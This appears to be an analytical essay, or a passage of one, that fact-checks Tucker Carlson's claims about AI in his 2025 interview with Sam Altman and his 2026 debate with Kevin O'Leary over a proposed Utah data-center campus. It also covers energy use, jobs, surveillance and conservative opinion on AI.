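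Carlson then raised countries where assisted dying is legal. Altman had just said that ChatGPT's official position was that suicide is bad, but he could imagine it telling a terminally ill adult that an assisted death was "in your option space", without recommending it. A moment later he said ChatGPT should not be "for or against things", and admitted that he was thinking on the spot. OpenAI's document already partly addressed the question, using euthanasia as an example of an issue on which the model takes no side. But the document also forbids the model to encourage or enable self-harm, and OpenAI had not explained how to reconcile the two rules for a dying patient in Canada.

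Carlson then misdescribed Altman's answer, telling him he had said it was okay for the machine to "steer people toward suicide". He also claimed that countries with legal assisted dying were killing people by the thousands for poverty, bad housing and depression. Canada recorded more than 15,000 assisted deaths in 2023, but in about 96 percent of them the patient's natural death was already reasonably foreseeable, and Canada did not accept poverty or mental illness alone as grounds. Poor housing seems to have influenced a disabled person's choice in some troubling cases, but these do not add up to thousands. Carlson's underlying position, that anyone who opposes killing should oppose it in these cases too, does not depend on the number, and Altman called it coherent.

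When Carlson pressed him to say what tormented him, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still take their own lives. He reasoned that about 15,000 people worldwide kill themselves each week and that about 10 percent of the world uses ChatGPT. Both of his figures are slightly high. Fortune cites the World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 suicides a year, or 13,800 a week. Pirate Wires (2025) put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 700 million, which was between 8 and 9 percent of humanity. Those numbers give roughly 1,200 people a week.

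The estimate also assumes that users kill themselves at the same rate as everybody else. They may not, because suicide rates vary a great deal by age, sex and country, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Altman made a bigger leap when he added that these people "probably talked about it" with the chatbot. His multiplication shows how many users might die, not what they discussed or whether ChatGPT made any death more or less likely. OpenAI published better evidence that October, estimating that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is more than a million people a week, so the chatbot has far more chances to help or to do harm than the figure of 1,500 suggests.

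OpenAI did change its practice. Six days after the interview came out, Altman announced that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further steps. On 3 October 2025 the company updated its standard model to recognize distress better and point people to crisis services. Later that month it extended the Spec's section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and told the model not to encourage emotional reliance on itself. In December it added rules for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse to join in self-harm or help conceal it, and should encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult.

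### Soldiers, subpoenas and fingerprints

Carlson asked whether Altman would let governments use his technology to kill people. Altman said OpenAI would not build "killer attack drones". He suspected that many people in the military asked ChatGPT for advice and did not know "exactly how to feel about that". Three months before the interview, the Pentagon had awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for warfighting as well as office work, though Altman made it sound as if soldiers had found ChatGPT on their own. In December 2024, OpenAI had also announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, to defend against drones.

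Neither deal was for an attack drone, and OpenAI emphasized uses such as health care for troops and cyber defense. Altman's answer may have been literally true, but it left out the deals, which listeners most needed to know about. Carlson didn't challenge the answer or mention either deal.

Asked about totalitarian control, Altman said he would most like to see a law creating what he called AI privilege. It would stop the government from obtaining a person's conversations with an AI about health or legal problems, much as privilege protects conversations with a doctor or lawyer. He confirmed that, without such a law, officials could demand the records from OpenAI. The proposal deserves support, because people now tell chatbots things they would once have told only a professional. Privilege is limited even for human professionals, however, as American federal courts recognize it for lawyers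 and psychotherapists but not for doctors in general. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged.

AI privilege would also help OpenAI. The New York Times had won a court order in a copyright case requiring the company to preserve users' chats, and OpenAI was then fighting it. The law would address only a small part of Carlson's question, since a government that runs its own AI to watch people doesn't need to subpoena their chatbot conversations.

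Carlson's last worry was that convincing fakes of voices and faces would force everyone to prove their identity with biometrics, such as fingerprints or eye scans, and so end privacy. Altman suggested that families agree on code words and that presidents sign urgent messages cryptographically, with a digital signature that a forger cannot copy. Neither method uses biometrics, so Carlson was wrong to think that verification requires them "by definition", though banks may well push customers to use them because fingerprints are convenient. Altman opposed mandatory biometrics, even for boarding a plane, but said he liked some "privacy preserving biometrics". He didn't mention that he had co-founded a company that scans people's irises to prove they are human, and Carlson didn't ask about it.

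### Altman's forecast for jobs

Altman was confident that AI would replace many people who do customer support by phone or computer. He was equally confident that it would not replace nurses, because patients want a person with them however good the machine's advice is. He said programmers had become much more productive and the world wanted far more software than it had, but he was unsure whether there would be more or fewer programmers in five or ten years.

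Altman had heard that about half of all jobs change significantly every 75 years, though he said he had no idea if this was true. He expected much of the next change to come in a short burst, with less total turnover than people think. This is less reassuring than he intended, because changes packed into ten years would hit many people in mid-career, as Carlson had feared for the truck drivers. Altman thought a richer world could absorb change faster than it did in the industrial revolution. But he agreed that work also provides meaning and belonging, and that society was already "in a pretty bad place" in that respect.

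### The death of Suchir Balaji

Suchir Balaji was a researcher who had left OpenAI and publicly accused it of violating copyright law. He died in his San Francisco apartment in November 2024, aged 26. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, and the police found no evidence of foul play. His parents reject that finding. Carlson, who had interviewed Balaji's mother, told Altman that Balaji "was definitely murdered". He cited cut camera wires, blood in more than one room, a takeout order and the lack of a note. Most people who die by suicide leave no note, and none of the details Carlson cited shows that another person was in the apartment.

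Altman said he had also been suspicious after the first reports, but concluded from a second, more detailed one that Balaji's death was a suicide. Carlson told him that Balaji's mother blamed Altman for the death, but insisted that he was not accusing anyone himself. No evidence connects Altman to the death. Altman said that it still sounded like an accusation, and that Balaji's memory and family deserved more respect. He was right, because Carlson could have asked why the family doubted the ruling without declaring that Balaji was murdered, which no investigator had found.

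Pirate Wires wrote that the interview was going viral largely because of the few minutes about Balaji, but called them a sidebar to a "more fascinating" conversation about whose principles an AI should follow. Its writer found Carlson's morality somewhat rigid and teased Altman for not simply saying that he believed in God, yet went back and forth on whom to root for. Fortune's account did not mention Balaji and led with Altman's remark that he had not had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched.

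## Data centers, jobs and surveillance in 2026

On 14 May 2026 Carlson devoted a two-hour episode of his show to data centers. He opened with a monologue of nearly an hour and then debated Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor from the television show *Shark Tank*. O'Leary wants to build an enormous data center campus called Stratos in Box Elder County, a rural Utah county of about 65,000 people. Ten days before the episode, the three county commissioners had voted for the project. Thousands of people protested at the meeting, according to News From The States, and the commissioners moved to a private room to escape the shouting.

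In the monologue, Carlson combined his older worries into one complaint. He argued that residents would bear the costs of AI and might then lose half of the well-paid jobs to it. Government payments could not make up for the lost work, he said, because people live to create. He also warned that officials would use AI to watch everybody, until America resembled the China that Americans feared, and he objected that nobody had consulted the public.

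Carlson began with what he saw as hypocrisy. He said the people in charge had treated burning fossil fuels as a sin for at least 15 years, and now the same people, including Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock, wanted much more electricity for AI. But he overstated the point when he said, according to the transcript in StationLM's *DEBATE* (2026), that AI would produce more heat and carbon dioxide than "really any other human activity in recorded history". Data centers of all kinds use less than 2 percent of the world's electricity. The local effect could still be large. Generating nine gigawatts from gas around the clock would emit roughly 30 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, about half of what Utah emits now.

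### Nine gigawatts and who pays for them

Carlson said the finished campus would draw nine gigawatts, more than twice what Utah uses. The comparison is correct, since the state averages about four gigawatts. He then compared the campus with Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington, which he said used "about a quarter of a gigawatt every year", or 258 million kilowatts, "something like that".

Here Carlson confused power with energy. Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, measured in watts, and a gigawatt is a billion watts. Energy is the total used over a period, measured on household bills in kilowatt-hours. Boeing's factory cannot draw 258 million kilowatts, because that is about a fifth of the generating capacity of the United States. Carlson presumably meant 258 million kilowatt-hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average draw would be about 29,000 kilowatts, or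 29 megawatts. Nine gigawatts is 9,000 megawatts, about 300 times as much, whereas Carlson's numbers implied only 36 times.

His mistake therefore made his own case look weaker. However, he named no source for the Boeing figure, and Boeing does not appear to publish one for the plant. The campus may also never reach the full nine gigawatts, though even O'Leary's first phase of 1.5 gigawatts would equal about 50 Everett factories. Carlson's size comparison was less fair. He compared the factory's 92 acres with 40,000 acres in Utah, but the first figure is roughly the area of one building and the second was the whole project area, most of it open land.

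Carlson also told viewers that a Nevada power company had just informed the 55,000 permanent residents of Lake Tahoe that it would stop supplying them after 2027, because a data center needed every watt. The company, NV Energy, sells power wholesale to a smaller utility, Liberty, which serves about 49,000 customers on the Californian side of the lake. Liberty's customers are not losing their electricity, but Liberty has to buy it elsewhere because NV Energy is ending that arrangement in 2027. Liberty may well pay more, and data centers are one reason power in northern Nevada is in demand. NV Energy will go on serving its own customers on the Nevada shore.

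Data centers' effect on other people's electricity bills varies by place. A big new customer can lower everyone's rates by sharing the fixed cost of the power lines, and researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew. But when supply is short, such a customer pushes prices up. On the grid that serves Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, the independent market monitor has blamed data centers for billions of dollars in extra charges. O'Leary answered that his campus would burn gas on site to make its own power. That would spare the local grid, but the campus would still compete with other buyers for gas and turbines.

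O'Leary was less convincing on taxes, where Carlson had the better argument. Carlson asked why taxpayers should subsidize a business whose tenants were among the richest companies in the world. O'Leary replied that states compete for such projects and that he could build in Texas instead. Mediaite's *Tucker Carlson Accuses MAGA Star Kevin O’Leary of ‘Gaming’ the System* quotes him as saying, "Tucker, welcome to America, buddy." This competition explains why Utah offers tax breaks, and the state could still gain if the remaining taxes exceed what the campus costs the public. But if O'Leary would build somewhere in America anyway, the breaks only change which state gets the campus, and the country as a whole loses the revenue.

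### Work and purpose

O'Leary promised 10,000 construction jobs and 2,000 permanent ones. Carlson answered that New York City uses about as much energy as the data center would and has almost 5 million jobs. No industrial site would match that ratio, and 2,000 jobs would matter a great deal in Box Elder County. But they are few for the money, since the total cost given in *Shark Tank’s Kevin O’Leary wants to build a massive $100 billion data center* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) works out to $50 million for each permanent job.

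O'Leary then said that the jobs that mattered would come from AI itself, which would create millions. People once expected television to wipe out jobs in radio, he said, and they were wrong. He conceded that robots would probably replace people who flip hamburgers. But a television set could not do any of the jobs that television created. If AI can do the new jobs as well as the old ones, earlier inventions offer little reassurance. Altman had been more cautious with Carlson the previous September, when he would not say whether there would be more or fewer programmers.

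According to StationLM's summary, Carlson said the people who build AI admit that it will eliminate 50 percent of "high-paying intellectual jobs". The figure appears to come from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Carlson's version is much broader, since entry-level jobs are rarely the best paid, and Amodei said only that AI "could" eliminate them. Amodei's forecast is still alarming, because he thought unemployment might reach 10 to 20 percent.

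Carlson had already heard the main reply to such forecasts on 13 December 2025, when he was a guest on All-In (2025), a podcast hosted by technology investors. According to a summary in Spoken Goods' *Tucker Carlson* (2025), the participants discussed a Yale study that found no discernible labor market disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Employers had blamed AI for only 4.7 percent of that year's layoffs. The hosts also pointed to construction workers whose wages had risen by 30 percent because of data centers. These figures are good evidence that mass unemployment had not begun by late 2025, but they are a poor guide to the next five years because AI systems can now do far longer and harder tasks than they could then.

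If AI eliminates jobs, the usual proposal for sharing the gains is universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Carlson rejects it. "The point of living is to create," he said in May, so he thought a machine that creates would take away people's joy. In October he compared welfare families with people who inherit a fortune and said that paying people to do nothing is "the fastest way to destroy them", rich or poor.

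The evidence does not support so strong a claim. In a large American trial that Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a little over an hour less per week than a comparison group, and most lived much as before. Millions of retired people also live on money they no longer work for, often happily. But the people in the trial could still find jobs, and retired people have usually had a career. The Austrian village of Marienthal, where sociologists studied families after the only factory closed around 1930, is a closer match to Carlson's fear. Although the villagers had far more free time, they read less, walked more slowly and dropped out of clubs. They were also very poor, so nobody can say how much of this a generous income would have prevented.

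Carlson's claim about creation has a different weakness, which is that a machine that makes something well does not stop a person from making it too. More people play chess now than before computers beat the world champion. But people may lose the chance to be paid for what they make, because a client who needs an illustration often doesn't care who drew it. So his argument is really about being needed by others, and that concern is well founded.

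### Surveillance and the race with China

O'Leary wanted to hurry because of China, saying he did not want his children to be "told what to eat for breakfast by the Chinese" in 20 years. Carlson complained that nobody ever explained what disaster would follow if China got ahead. He said China already had the bigger economy, with only hundreds of data centers to America's thousands. China's economy is bigger only after adjusting for its lower prices. The number of data centers is a poor measure of computing power, though America also leads in computing power.

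Yet Carlson had conceded much of O'Leary's case in his own monologue. He said that the most technologically advanced countries are the most powerful, and that "the tribe with bows and arrows beats the tribe with spears". He disputes that ordinary Americans would be any freer if their side won. O'Leary never showed that the contest with China depends on one campus in Utah.

Carlson had warned on All-In about "the awesome power that AI gives governments", as quoted in Rude Vulture's *Tucker Carlson Warns AI Will Eliminate Jobs*. He thought "the obvious next 10 years" would bring mass unemployment, then repression to control the unemployed. Rude Vulture also attributes to him the complaint that "safety" is a cover for censorship, but the speaker was more likely David Sacks, a host of the show who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time and has often made the same argument.

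Police cameras and phone records have produced more material than officers could ever look at, which protected people's privacy. An AI system can read every message and follow every car. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for a person's phone-location history, but agencies have got around such limits by buying similar data from private brokers. Carlson is right to worry about AI surveillance, and the danger does not depend on further progress in AI.

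However, limits on what officials may collect, buy and search would curb surveillance far more than blocking data centers would. Recognizing faces and license plates takes modest computing power, so China was able to build its camera network years before anyone planned a nine-gigawatt campus. American police will still have their cameras even if O'Leary never builds his data center.

In the May monologue, Carlson also suspected that warnings about a machine takeover might distract people from the nearer danger of officials using AI against them. He produced no evidence that anyone spreads the warnings for that purpose. The suspicion doesn't fit well with Soares, whom he interviewed four months later, because the worldwide halt Soares supports would keep superintelligence from governments too. Both dangers may be real, and a state would face both if it handed its policing to AI systems it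 could not control.

### Box Elder County after the debate

O'Leary told Carlson that China did not want Americans to build data centers or gas turbines, and alleged that Chinese money was behind the opposition. He made a similar claim on Fox Business. Fox later apologized on air, saying there was "no evidence" for it, according to Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*. Many residents paid a $15 fee to object to the transfer of 1,900 acre-feet of water from a ranch to the campus, as Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026) reported. They worried most about the shrinking Great Salt Lake.

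Three weeks after the debate, O'Leary removed about 20,000 acres from the project area under pressure from the president of Utah's Senate, according to KPCW's *Kevin O’Leary to scale back Utah project* (2026). He also admitted that he had "screwed up" the launch and should have dealt with environmental concerns from the start, East Idaho News reported in *Kevin O’Leary admits he ‘screwed up’ initial rollout of Box Elder County data center* (2026).

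Carlson's complaint that nobody asked the public is well supported here. Opponents petitioned for a referendum, but the county attorney refused it, saying the commissioners had made administrative decisions rather than new law. The opponents went to court. *A fight over one word* (Banta, 2026) explains that the case also depends on whether state law makes the county's consent "irrevocable". Box Elder voters had no question about the project on their November ballot.

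The project is still planned but has not been built. On 1 October 2026, KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead though debate has died down* reported that three lawsuits were pending and that engineering and environmental studies were under way. O'Leary's company has limited the first phase to 1.5 gigawatts but still talks of eventually reaching nine. It promises that the completed campus will use less than 900,000 gallons of water a day. That limit is about 1,000 acre-feet a year, roughly half the transfer residents objected to in the spring.

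### Rhetoric and policy

On 30 October 2026 Carlson spoke about data centers again, much more angrily. Kaloi (2026) reports in *Tucker Carlson Goes on Wild Rant Against Data Centers* that he compared them to a prison that the inmates have to pay for. He said the money would go to billionaires while everyone else could hope for a government check at best, and asked, "How about I overthrow the government now?"

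This was a rhetorical question. He described no plan, asked nothing of his viewers, and went straight on to "Like, are you kidding?" In 2024, by contrast, he had insisted to Rogan that he was serious about striking data centers. His claim that "no one is even pretending" data centers will improve people's lives is false, since O'Leary had spent an hour in May telling him how they would.

In May he had also brought up Larry Fink's fear that people might attack data centers with drones. StationLM's account of the episode does not show Carlson encouraging or proposing an attack.

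Carlson has taken few specific policy positions. In 2018 he wanted to ban driverless trucks. In 2026 he opposed tax breaks for data centers, telling O'Leary that "it's not the job of taxpayers to subsidize a private business". He asked whether taxpayers would get shares in return, but did not propose that they should. He would keep surveillance technology away from anyone with institutional power, but he does not appear to have endorsed a particular bill, a limit on what the police may do with AI, or a moratorium on data centers.

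### A divided right

Many other conservative commentators share Carlson's worries about AI. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media in order to criticize them, collected remarks from May and June 2026. Its choice of quotations should be treated with some caution, but the general picture is clear. The podcaster Candace Owens urged people to "cause an uproar" over data centers near them, and Megyn Kelly feared for children's livelihoods. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, joined more than 60 of the president's allies in asking for government tests of AI models. Matt Walsh of The Daily Wire came closest to Carlson's view, asking what good it would do to beat China if the result was poverty and constant surveillance.

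Walsh's colleague Ben Shapiro disagrees with him. Shapiro argued that AI would lower prices, and dismissed complaints about water by pointing out how much almonds use. The radio host Glenn Beck had signed an open letter calling for limits on AI but still supported data centers, and he asked opponents how they would like their grandchildren to live "under the thumb" of a Chinese AI. Buck Sexton, another radio host, argued in The Clay Travis and Buck Sexton Show's *Buck Brief* (2026) that asking America to slow down could have major consequences while China keeps developing its own AI. He published that episode on 10 September, the day before Carlson released the Soares interview, so it was not a response to the interview.

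The public is closer to Carlson than to Sexton. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026), which lists utility bills, water and air pollution among the opponents' reasons.

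There is no evidence that Carlson influenced any of this opinion. The poll measured Americans' views of AI but not the sources of those views, and his show is unlikely to account for its Democratic majority. In Box Elder County, the crowd shouted at the commissioners ten days before he devoted an episode to them. A survey that followed his viewers and similar non-viewers over time might detect an effect, but nobody appears to have done one.
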